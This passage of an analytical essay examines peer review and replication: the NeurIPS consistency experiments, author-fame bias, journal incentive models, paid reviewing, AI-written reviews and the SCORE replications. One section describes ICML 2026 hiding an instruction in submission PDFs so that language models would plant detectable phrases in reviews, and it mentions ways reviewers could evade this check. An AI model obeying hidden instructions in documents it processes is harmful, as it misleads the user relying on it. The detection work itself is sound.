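These counts may understate what reviewers notice, because someone who has found two fatal errors has little reason to list the rest. Editors also combine several reports. If each reviewer has a one-in-four chance of finding a given error, as in the trial by Godlee and colleagues, and reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one of three finds it is about 58% (1 − 0.75³). The average would be lower if some errors were easier to find than others, because the reviewers would then tend to find the same ones.

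A 58% chance of discovery could be enough to deter careless work. In the earlier example, skipping checks saved a researcher one month. If three reviewers always read the paper, careful work becomes the better choice once discovery would set her back about 1.7 months, and a rejection can easily delay a paper by that long. But this applies only to faults that a reader can find in the text. If she reports only the analyses that worked, or fabricates data competently, reviewers will hardly ever notice, and she won't be deterred by a rejection she doesn't expect.

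### Would another committee reach the same decision?

Organisers of NeurIPS have twice tested whether two sets of reviewers reach the same decision about the same paper. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. They report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%.

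To interpret that figure, suppose that both committees accept papers at random, each at a rate a. They will then disagree on a share of papers equal to:

2a(1 − a)

The two committees in 2014 each accepted roughly a quarter of the papers, so random decisions would have produced disagreement on about 37.5% of them. The committees disagreed less often than that, but each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

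Cortes and Lawrence trace much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They used about 6,000 review scores to split each score into a part shared by reviewers of the same paper and a part specific to one reviewer. After they corrected for some reviewers being generally harsher than others, the two parts were about equal.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and neither committee knew that a second one existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected if papers had been accepted at random at the same rate. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, and of the papers one committee rejected, the other accepted 14.9%. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that reviews had become noisier since 2014, although the conference had grown more than fivefold and many researchers believed that they had.

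Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted the committees as agreeing if one had rejected a paper and the other had marked it as a weak acceptance, disagreement fell to 16.0%. They also showed chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed. In 48% of the replies the chair called the paper borderline, in 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. In some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed, as one would expect from the planted-error trials.

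One weakness of the experiment is that authors did not treat the two copies equally. For 50 papers, they replied only to the reviewers who had given the higher scores, which may have skewed the comparison somewhat.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective. The last column of the table follows from the acceptance rate.

| Papers accepted | Share accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | The same, if decisions were random |
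|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for a talk or special mention | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All except weak acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Actual decisions plus near misses | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The two committees agreed on the top papers hardly more often than they would have by chance. One chose 29 papers for a talk or special mention, the other chose 25, and they agreed on three. The honours that hiring committees reward most are therefore the least reliable guide to quality.

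Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment since 2021. *The Review Lottery* (Huang 2026), a preprint, instead uses the public review scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025 to estimate how often two committees would disagree. The estimate is 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend while submissions grew about 24-fold. This is probably too low, because the same method gave 21.9% for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where committees actually disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that received a decision. One likely reason is that ICLR publishes only the scores reviewers gave after discussion, by which time the scores have moved closer together.

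Two committees could make the same decisions and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if both simply accepted the papers with the most references, they would agree perfectly. So they looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was weak but real, at 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. However, citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation among them harder to detect.

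### Does the author's name change the verdict?

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little for work of similar quality. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether it affects peer review. Two of them, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and the early-career researcher Sabiou Inoua, worked at the same university and had written a finance paper together. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

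The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers who had agreed to read the paper before seeing any author's name. Reviewers recommended rejection in 65% of reports when the manuscript carried Inoua's name, 48% when it carried no name, and 23% when it carried Smith's. The journal had recently published 93% of the manuscripts it sent back for revision after the first round, so a paper that avoids rejection at this stage is very likely to be published. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions.

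Names also affected who agreed to review. Of the researchers who answered the invitation, 39% accepted when it named Smith, compared with 31% when it named nobody and 29% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who accepted knowing that Inoua was the author judged the paper more mildly than the others did. When Huber and colleagues accounted for this, the unknown author's disadvantage was no longer statistically significant, but the famous author's advantage remained. The experiment used one paper at one journal, and because it compared only one pair of names, it can't separate the effect of fame from that of anything else reviewers might infer from a name, such as nationality.

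An editor who knows that a laureate wrote a paper can already weigh her past work, which may be good evidence about the new paper. The editor needs the reviewer to judge the paper itself rather than rely on her reputation. If reviewers excuse weak evidence because the author is famous, weak claims are least likely to be exposed when they come from the people others are most likely to believe.

*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an older and better-known study that is harder to interpret. Peters and Ceci (1982) took twelve published psychology articles, replaced the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented low-status ones, and resubmitted the articles to the journals that had published them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article. The journals rejected eight of the nine articles that went through review, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". Some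 of these reversals may have had nothing to do with status, since the NeurIPS committees also rejected half of each other's choices without seeing any names.

Hiding authors' names from reviewers can make decisions fairer. Google Research's *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* describes an experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search, where the organisers gave each paper two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Those who could see the names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions significantly more. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers saw names. Conferences differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the WSDM experiment.

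Hiding authors' names does little to help reviewers find errors. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, reviewers who did not know who the authors were found no more errors than those who did, and were less likely to recommend rejection. An earlier trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), found that hiding names improved reviews. Editors sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers, removing the authors' names from one copy. Reviews of the copies without names scored 3.5 out of 5 for quality, against 3.1 for the others. But when van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans ran a similar trial at the BMJ, hiding names made no meaningful difference to the quality of reviews or to the reviewers' recommendations.

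Names are also hard to hide. Blinding failed for about a quarter of reviewers in the 1990 trial, and for between a third and a half in later trials. When anonymity is optional, the researchers who gain most from being recognised can leave their names on. The publisher IOP encouraged authors at its physics journals to remove their names, and *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*, which covers 156,015 submissions to 57 journals, found that more prominent first authors were less likely to do so.

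### What review does achieve

Peer review could raise standards by blocking weak papers, improving papers before they are published, or making authors more careful before they submit. The evidence is strongest for blocking weak papers.

In 2018 the computer scientist Hannah Bast had two committees judge all 51 submissions to one track of an algorithms conference, the European Symposium on Algorithms. She reports in *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* (Communications of the ACM) that the sets of accepted papers overlapped by 58%, compared with 24% for random choices. The committees agreed most about the worst papers. One judged 20 papers to be clear rejects and the other 17, and neither considered accepting any paper on the other's list. They agreed much less about the best papers. Of nine that one committee considered clear accepts, the other rejected four. Bast took great care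 to keep discussions going, and the field is small and close-knit, so committees at larger conferences probably agree less.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in their preprint *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, reach a similar conclusion with a computer model fitted to the NeurIPS experiments. They define a paper's quality as what all readers' judgments of it have in common. In the model, a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% has a 74% chance of acceptance, and one from the bottom half has a 5% chance. This gap is wide enough to meet Tiokhin and colleagues' condition for honest submission to work. A submission cost equal to a tenth of the conference's extra value to the author would make papers in the bottom half not worth submitting, while those in the top quarter would still be worth submitting. But because there are so many weak papers, about one accepted paper in ten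 comes from the bottom half.

A paper rejected by one venue can still appear in another. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, at least 427 were later published in other conferences and journals, many of them highly regarded. Some deserved publication, and one received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. A careless paper can also get published this way if its author keeps submitting it until she finds reviewers who miss the fault.

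There is less evidence that review improves papers. Authors often make the changes reviewers suggest, but measuring the benefit requires comparable papers that did not receive the same comments. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* mentions one trial in which some papers received an extra review based on reporting guidelines, which may have improved them slightly. The result was inconclusive, and the trial tested an addition to ordinary review rather than ordinary review itself. *Peer Review* reports that in 2003 the Cochrane Collaboration, which evaluates medical evidence, found little evidence to support using editorial peer review to ensure the quality of biomedical research. That finding reflects the shortage of good studies as much as their results.

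The effect on authors before they submit could be the largest of the three, but nobody appears to have measured it directly. Planted-error trials can't detect it, because authors who expect reviewers to find a mistake may correct it before submitting. Kiri and colleagues' model of a top journal shows only that such an effect is possible. The NeurIPS authors who replied to only one set of reviewers at least behaved as such models assume, by putting their effort where it seemed likely to help.

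Authors' overconfidence probably weakens this effect, because an author who expects reviewers to like her paper has less reason to keep working on it. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked NeurIPS authors in 2021 how likely their papers were to be accepted, the median answer was about 70%, nearly three times the actual acceptance rate.

### Should journals stop reviewing papers before publication?

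Heesen and Bright argue in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021) for abolishing peer review before publication. Scientists would put papers online when they considered them ready, and readers would judge them afterwards. Journals could still select and promote papers that were already public. Heesen and Bright go through the likely effects one by one and argue that, wherever the evidence allows a reasonably confident verdict, abolition would make things better or no worse.

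The clearest gains are that results would reach other researchers months sooner and reviewers could spend the time on their own work. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that, if a proper review takes two hours, the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026 required about 184,000 hours of reviewing, or 92 years of full-time work, and that three-quarters of it went on papers the conference rejected. *Publishing Without Journals* also objects that review is unreliable, citing the NeurIPS experiments and Peters and Ceci, and proposes an open archive with signed reviews.

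One of two serious objections that Heesen and Bright discuss is that people outside a field would lose the signal that a journal's acceptance gives them. The planted-error trials show that this signal is weaker than many of them suppose. It is still useful if reviewers reliably remove the worst papers, as they did in Bast's experiment. Without review, every reader would have to do the sorting that three reviewers now do once.

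The other objection is that abolishing peer review could strengthen the Matthew effect. Readers with thousands of unreviewed papers to choose from would probably choose by name, and Huber and colleagues' results suggest that they would also judge by name. An unknown researcher can now send her work to a conference whose reviewers have to read it and aren't told her name. This protects her only where names are actually hidden, so the argument supports anonymous review rather than review in general.

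A further difficulty is that Heesen and Bright's argument gives little weight to unmeasured effects, including peer review's effect on how carefully authors prepare their papers. The larger this effect is, the more abolishing prepublication review would reduce that care. Kiri and colleagues' model suggests that abolition could also help, because weak certification can discourage colleagues from verifying a paper later. Heesen's earlier model implies that abolition would not stop researchers from rushing their work.

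Several proposals would keep review but change what it is for. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention that reviewers could check only whether a paper is technically correct, as the journal PLOS One does, and leave readers to judge its importance. Bast suggests that when reviewers disagree about a paper, the committee should decide by lottery whether to accept it, with better odds for higher scores. She expects this to be no more random than the present system and less biased.

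Arbuzov and colleagues propose giving only the most promising papers a full review. After an optional automated screen, researchers would rank short summaries of the papers, and reviewers would then read the top 300 of every 1,000 submissions in full. In their simulation, this takes little more than half the current hours and accepts 95.5% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, instead of 74%. They had to assume how accurately people can judge a paper from a summary, because nobody has measured it. Authors whose papers were eliminated early would receive no written comments, so they would lose whatever help review now gives them in improving their work.

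## Why would reviewers and journals check carefully?

A thorough review takes hours that the reviewer could spend on her own research. In a proposal, the US National Institutes of Health assumes six hours per review, according to University of Utah's *NIH proposes new limits on allowable publication costs*. The review mostly benefits the journal, the authors and later readers. Reviewers are usually anonymous, so a good report does little for the reviewer's reputation with anyone but the editor.

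Even the editor sees only the reviewer's report and has to guess how closely the reviewer read the paper. Most reviewers in the planted-error trials missed most of the errors, so missing one is weak evidence of carelessness and a poor basis for a penalty.

### Why a journal might prefer inaccurate review

Journals could press reviewers to check more carefully, but they would do so only if they wanted accurate decisions. In *Academic journals, incentives, and the quality of peer review*, Zollman, García and Handfield (2024) ask how much effort a journal would choose to put into review. In their model, paper quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reviewers estimate a paper's quality with a random error, and the journal accepts the paper if the estimate reaches its standard. The journal chooses both the standard and the typical size of the error, but only reducing the error takes effort.

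Zollman and colleagues compare a journal that wants the highest average quality of published papers with one that wants the highest rejection rate. They first assume that authors submit every paper. Both journals then announce the highest possible standard, 1, but neither pays for perfect review. If the error in review has a standard deviation of 0.1, a journal rejects 96% of papers, and its published papers have an average quality of 0.94. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.2, the rejection rate falls to 92% and the average quality to 0.87. Accuracy helps both journals, but it matters less to the one that wants a high rejection rate, because rejecting a good paper raises that rate as much as rejecting a bad one. At costs that Zollman and colleagues consider plausible, that journal spends less on review.

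Now let authors decide whether to submit. Each author knows the quality of her paper and how the journal makes decisions. Publication is worth 1 to her and rejection costs her c. If her chance of acceptance is a, she expects to gain a − (1 − a)c, so she submits when:

a > c/(1 + c)

If a researcher gains 1 from an acceptance and loses 0.25 from a rejection, she will submit only when her chance of acceptance is above 20%. Suppose a field has 20 good papers and 80 weak ones, each by a different researcher. A journal with accurate review accepts 90% of good papers and 5% of weak ones, so researchers with weak papers don't submit. The journal receives 20 papers and rejects two, or 10%. If its review becomes less accurate and accepts 70% of good papers and 25% of weak ones, all 100 researchers submit. The journal now rejects 66% of submissions and looks much more selective, although only 14 of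 the 34 papers it publishes are good. A journal that wants a high rejection rate therefore needs review inaccurate enough that researchers with weak papers will submit.

A journal that cares about quality benefits when authors hold back weak papers, but it also puts less effort into review because fewer weak papers arrive. Higher submission costs therefore make its review less accurate, although the average quality of its published papers still rises. This qualifies the case that Tiokhin and colleagues made for submission costs, because they assumed the accuracy of review was fixed.

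The results change if rejection does more harm to researchers with better papers, for instance because a delay matters more when the work is important. Researchers with the worst papers then lose almost nothing if they are rejected, so they submit anyway, while some with better papers don't submit. A journal that wants a high rejection rate may even benefit from deterring the best papers.

The model has only one journal, so authors cannot switch to a competitor that makes better decisions. Zollman and colleagues also concede that the evidence that journals pursue high rejection rates is anecdotal. Their model is more convincing as a reason to distrust rejection rates as a measure of quality than as a description of how editors behave. It also suggests that outsiders could learn more from a modest standard applied accurately than from a very high one applied loosely.

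### How more submissions can make review worse

Even a journal that wants accurate review depends on a limited supply of good reviewers. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) starts from a model that Adda and Ottaviani developed for research grants. In the model, an elite journal has room for a fixed share k of all papers, and another journal publishes the rest. Authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are, and reviewers form a separate rough estimate. Submitting to the elite journal costs c, whether or not it accepts the paper, and publication there is worth v more than publication elsewhere.

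Rank authors from 0 to 1 by how good they believe their papers are, and let a(q) be the chance of acceptance for the author at rank q. If q* is the rank of the least confident author who submits, two conditions determine the outcome:

v × a(q*) = c

∫ a(q) dq from q* to 1 = k

In the first equation, the least confident author who submits just breaks even. In the second, the journal sets its standard so that accepted papers exactly fill its space. The table gives the solutions for a journal with room for 20% of all papers. Paper quality and the error in authors' judgement of their own work each have a standard deviation of 1.

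| Value of publication relative to submission cost (v/c) | Standard deviation of reviewers' error | Authors who submit | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 55% | 37% |
| 5 | 2 | 66% | 31% |
| 10 | 1 | 74% | 27% |
| 10 | 2 | 90% | 22% |

Less accurate review brings in more papers because decisions depend more on luck, which favours authors with doubtful papers. Bergstrom and Gross add that more papers also make review less accurate. Editors prefer their most accurate reviewers, so when submissions rise they must overwork these people or turn to less accurate ones. If publishing in the elite journal becomes twice as valuable, the share of authors who submit rises from 55% to 74%. If the extra work then doubles reviewers' error, the share rises to 90%.

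Adding more elite journals gives reviewers more to read, because authors can try each in turn. Readers benefit, since authors with little chance give up sooner and the journals publish better papers. In an extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can submit as often as they like. Only the best papers are then worth submitting, and the journals eventually publish all of them. Review only keeps the odds of acceptance low enough to discourage everyone else. With v/c at 5, the weakest published paper goes through five submissions on average.

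Some of the pressures in the model are easy to observe. Bergstrom and Gross report that the number of published papers has grown by about 5% a year since 1952, faster than the number of university faculty, and that studies in a range of fields have found reviewers declining more invitations. The evidence that a heavier load makes decisions less accurate is much weaker, and the NeurIPS experiments found no increase in noise as the conference grew. Conferences may partly avoid the problem because a surge of authors also brings new reviewers.

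Bergstrom and Gross assess several ways to break the cycle. Editors can reject more papers without sending them to reviewers. In the settings they examined, this helped authors, readers and reviewers when there was a single elite journal. But journals that share reviewers have too little reason to do it, because each gets the full benefit of the reviews it requests, while the resulting reviewer fatigue hurts them all. Higher submission costs would discourage weak papers, but journals competing for authors have reason to keep them low. Editors could also judge revised papers themselves instead of sending them back to reviewers, and journals could pass on their reviews of rejected papers. Making elite publication less valuable would help too, though no journal can do that alone. Because the model takes the quality of papers as given, it cannot show whether any of these measures would make authors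 more careful.

### Paying reviewers and publishing their reports

Most journals don't pay reviewers. Cotton, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, tested paying them at *Critical Care Medicine*. For six months, the journal alternated between two weeks of ordinary invitations and two weeks of invitations offering $250. Of the 414 invitations that offered payment, 49.8% led to a finished review, compared with 42.2% of the 301 that didn't. Paid reviews arrived in 11 days instead of 12. Editors rated 205 of the 333 reviews and found no difference in quality between paid and unpaid ones.

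The journal paid for 206 reviews. At the unpaid rate, the same invitations would have produced about 175, so each additional review cost roughly $1,650. Reviewers were paid for finishing a review, regardless of its quality, so the trial provides little evidence about whether payment could make them more careful.

The journal Biology Open pays reviewers only if their review is on time and meets the editor's standards. Reviewers who have signed up in advance receive £220 per paper, according to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*. The average time to a first decision in 2025 was 5.5 working days under this scheme and 37.7 under ordinary review. Reviewers accepted 67% of the paid invitations and 23% of the others, and editors gave low scores to fewer of the paid reports. But the paid reviewers had volunteered for fast work, and the journal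 used the scheme only where it had suitable experts available, so some of the difference probably comes from who took part.

The scheme also has costs beyond the fees. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers* (2025) puts the cost of the 2024 pilot at £50,000 to £60,000, of which £16,820 went to reviewers. Much of the rest paid for staff, software and contracts, and some of those costs would not recur. One option in the NIH proposal would help journals afford to pay reviewers. It would limit what grants can pay for a publication to $2,000, or $3,000 if the journal pays its reviewers and publishes the reviews. At the NIH's assumed rate of $50 an hour, the extra $1,000 would cover three reviews and leave $100 for administration.

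Bergstrom and Gross warn that payment could drive away people who now review out of a sense of duty. An experiment at the Journal of Public Economics by Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) offers some reassurance. Reviewers offered $100 to meet a four-week deadline were faster than reviewers given the same deadline without money, and they were no slower than that group after the payments ended. The quality of reports barely changed. None of these studies measured whether paid reviewers find more errors. Sending papers with planted errors to paid and unpaid reviewers would test this directly.

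Publishing reviews would let other people judge them. In a randomised trial at the BMJ, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) told some reviewers that their signed reviews might appear online. These reviewers spent longer on their reports but did not write meaningfully better ones, and many people refused to take part. ICLR, the machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews without reviewers' names, so a lazy review can embarrass the conference without harming the reviewer.

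### Making authors review

Conferences have more power over reviewers than most journals do, because many reviewers are also authors waiting for a decision. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) required submitters in 2026 to nominate a qualified author of each paper as a "reciprocal reviewer". Anyone who submitted four or more papers also had to review or help organise the conference, with some exemptions. If a reviewer neglected these duties, the organisers could reject all of her papers without review.

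This rule gives reviewers a good reason to turn in something on time. A researcher who loses a submission can lose months of work, so even a small chance of punishment could outweigh the few hours saved by skimming a paper. Organisers can punish a reviewer whose report is late, missing or two lines long, but they can't easily tell whether the reviewer checked a proof. The rule also brings in reluctant reviewers and punishes co-authors who did nothing wrong.

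Penalties need not be this severe, but some are too weak to matter. ICLR drops reviewers who repeatedly write poor reviews. This protects authors, but a researcher who never wanted to review may see it as a reward.

### Reviews written by AI

A long, detailed review used to be some evidence that the reviewer had spent time on the paper, but language models can now produce one with almost no effort from the reviewer. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. A reviewer who submits a model's opinion as her own has avoided the work of judging the paper, regardless of how good the opinion is.

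For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2025) required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for what they submitted. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, then classified 15,899 of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector he used. As a check, he ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated.

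That check does not cover reviews that people wrote and then polished with AI. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and used language models to polish them or to write new reviews of the same papers. Pangram's detector flagged 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and none of the human ones, but it also labelled 3.1% of the polished ones as AI-generated. Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% figure may be too high.

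AI polishing of human drafts probably explains only a small part of the 21% of ICLR reviews that the detector called AI-generated. Even if four-fifths of all the reviews had been polished this way, a 3.1% error rate would account for about 2.5 of the 21 percentage points. A harder case is a reviewer who reads the paper, notes a few points and asks a model to expand them. The detector may call that review AI-generated even though the judgement was human. Emi argues that reviewers had outsourced their judgement as well as their writing, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. But generous reviewers may be more likely to use AI.

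These errors limit how harshly a conference can punish reviewers. Saha and colleagues note that at a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% false-positive rate could produce 2,250 wrongful accusations. ICLR therefore used detectors only as a warning. If two detectors classified a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers told the area chair, who took this into account when judging the review's quality.

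ICML 2026 used a more reliable test and a much harsher penalty. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models at all, and the other let them use the models to understand papers and polish their writing. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

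They then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, where a language model would read it but a person normally would not. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any particular pair was below one in ten billion. A person checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden instruction. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance that they had wrongly flagged any review under the ban at 0.0001.

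The test caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. The organisers deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers had broken the rule. This penalty applied to 398 of the reviewers, as the other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for active submissions. The organisers also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were AI-generated.

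The true number of violations was probably higher. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, and a reviewer could avoid detection by rewriting the text or removing the instruction. Word of the method was circulating for almost the whole review period, but the test still caught hundreds of people. The 1% is not comparable with ICLR's 21%, because ICML counted only people who had accepted a ban and whose reviews contained the planted phrases.

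ICML could justify rejecting papers because its test almost never accused an innocent reviewer. But the test can't enforce a rule that allows polishing, because it shows that a reviewer gave the PDF to a model but not what she used the model for. It also doesn't detect carelessness. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they didn't judge the quality of the reviews they removed, and a reviewer who skimmed a paper and wrote three vague paragraphs herself would have broken neither policy.

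### Using what authors and other reviewers know

Organisers who can't observe how carefully people review can still look to authors for better information. The statistician Weijie Su proposed asking authors who submit several papers to rank them by quality. His isotonic mechanism then changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible so that no paper scores below one the author ranked lower. Suppose reviewers give paper A a 7 and paper B a 5. The scores stay the same if the author ranked A first, but both papers get a 6 if she ranked B first.

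A ranking that contradicts the reviewers therefore moves the scores closer together. This hurts an author who gains more from a rise in a high score than she loses from an equal fall in a low one. She does best to rank honestly, because reviewers are most likely to agree with the true order. But a simple cut-off can reverse the incentive. If the conference accepts every paper with a score of at least 6, the author in the example gets two papers accepted by lying but only one by ranking honestly.

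*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) collected 1,342 authors' rankings of their own papers, covering 2,592 submissions. Scores adjusted with these rankings estimated a paper's average review score better than the raw scores did. This shows that authors know something useful about their own papers, but the rankings did not affect decisions, so authors had nothing to gain by lying. The method also does not help with authors who submit only one paper.

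Peer prediction pays reviewers according to how their reports compare with other reviewers' reports, so nobody needs to know whether a paper is sound. Paying for agreement alone doesn't work. Suppose that a fifth of papers are flawed and careful readers independently judge any paper correctly 80% of the time. Two of them agree on 68% of papers. But each also calls 68% of papers sound, so someone who calls every paper sound without reading it agrees with them just as often. A better rule pays for agreement on the same paper and deducts the same amount for agreement between reports on different papers, which can only be due to chance. Careful readers agree on about 56% of pairs of different papers, 12 points less than on the same paper, so they earn money on average, while someone who always says "sound" earns nothing. To cover six hours of work at $50 an hour, each agreement would have to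 pay about $2,600.

Peer prediction works only if a reviewer expects her colleagues to read the paper too. If they all call every paper sound, reading carefully earns her nothing. Language models create another problem. Two reviewers who give the same paper to the same model will often agree about it, and peer prediction would pay them both even though neither has read the paper.

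## Does replication deter weak work?

Replication can correct the record by showing which published findings hold up. It can also deter weak work if researchers expect others to test what they publish. A replication project can greatly improve the record without deterring anyone, for example if it tests old papers whose authors had no reason to expect a check.

### What one replication can show

In the earlier example, researchers tested 1,000 hypotheses and got 125 positive results, of which 80 (64%) were true. Suppose others now repeat all 125 studies with new data, again with power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The replications succeed for 64 of the 80 true findings and for about two of the 45 false ones. A finding that replicates once is therefore about 97% likely to be true:

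(0.64 × 0.8) / (0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.05) ≈ 0.97

A finding that fails to replicate is still 27% likely to be true, because about 16 of the 59 failures are true findings that the replication missed. A second failure would lower that to about 7%. Although 64% of the findings are true, only 53% of the replications succeed, so a project's success rate differs from the share of findings that are true.

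### The SCORE replications

The broadest recent evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme on the credibility of the social and behavioural sciences funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that 865 researchers took part.

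For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) started with a random sample of 3,900 papers that 62 journals had published between 2009 and 2018, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Every claim they selected was a positive result backed by a statistical test. The final selection was no longer random, because they needed teams with the right expertise and resources. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, covering 274 claims. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample but 35% of the finished papers.

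Independent reviewers and, if willing, an original author assessed each team's plan before the study began. Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated by the most common criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and the figure is 49.3% when every paper counts equally. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but there were only 13 education papers, and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

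The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.10 for 1%. Some shrinkage was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, which are more likely than others to have been inflated by luck.

Smaller effects also make failures harder to interpret. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But a simple test with 545 observations, the median sample size of the replications, would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. So some replications probably failed because the effect, though real, was much smaller than the original paper reported.

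The success rate also depends on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data and testing whether the combined result was significant, which is generous because every original result was already positive. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. Under that criterion, a replication also fails if it finds a much larger effect.

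In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, another SCORE team (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) took one claim from each of 100 papers and had at least five independent analysts test it on the original data in whatever way they thought best. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original result on Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, and 57% came within 0.20. There was more agreement on the conclusions: 74% of the reanalyses supported the original paper's, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. An author who runs several defensible analyses will therefore often get a range of results, and can report only the most flattering one.

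Success rates varied widely across earlier replication projects. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, give rates of 39% for a large project in psychology, 61% for 18 economics studies and 62% for 21 studies from Nature and Science. Romero (2017) reports in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the biotechnology company Amgen could replicate only 11% of 53 landmark papers in cancer biology. Amgen was looking for findings it could turn into drugs, so its papers were not a random sample of the field. Fields can't be safely ranked by these figures, because the projects selected studies differently and the economics project covered only 18 studies.

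### Why a failed replication does not prove that anyone cut corners

A replication can fail because of bad luck, mistakes by the replicators, or a difference between the two studies that nobody thought important. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which feature of the original mattered.

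Careful work can also be wrong. In the example above, everyone kept to a false-positive rate of 0.05 and reported honestly, yet 47% of their findings failed the replication. If a careless laboratory lets its false-positive rate rise to 0.2, only 31% of its positive findings are true, and 72% fail. If a paper is equally likely to have come from a careful laboratory or this careless one, a single failed replication raises the chance that it came from the careless one to only about 60%.

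This overlap weakens deterrence, because careless work raises the risk of failure by only 25 percentage points. With the earlier gain of one month and loss of 20, colleagues would have to replicate about one paper in five to deter careless work, twice the rate in the original example.

Heavier penalties for findings that fail to replicate could make up for fewer replications, but many of these penalties would fall on careful researchers who had tested unlikely ideas. If half of a careful laboratory's hypotheses were true instead of one in ten, only 24% of its findings would fail to replicate. Researchers could therefore protect themselves by testing safer hypotheses, without becoming more careful. Tyner and colleagues note that nobody knows the best replication rate for a field, because risky research produces many false leads as well as occasional large rewards.

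### Why so few people replicate

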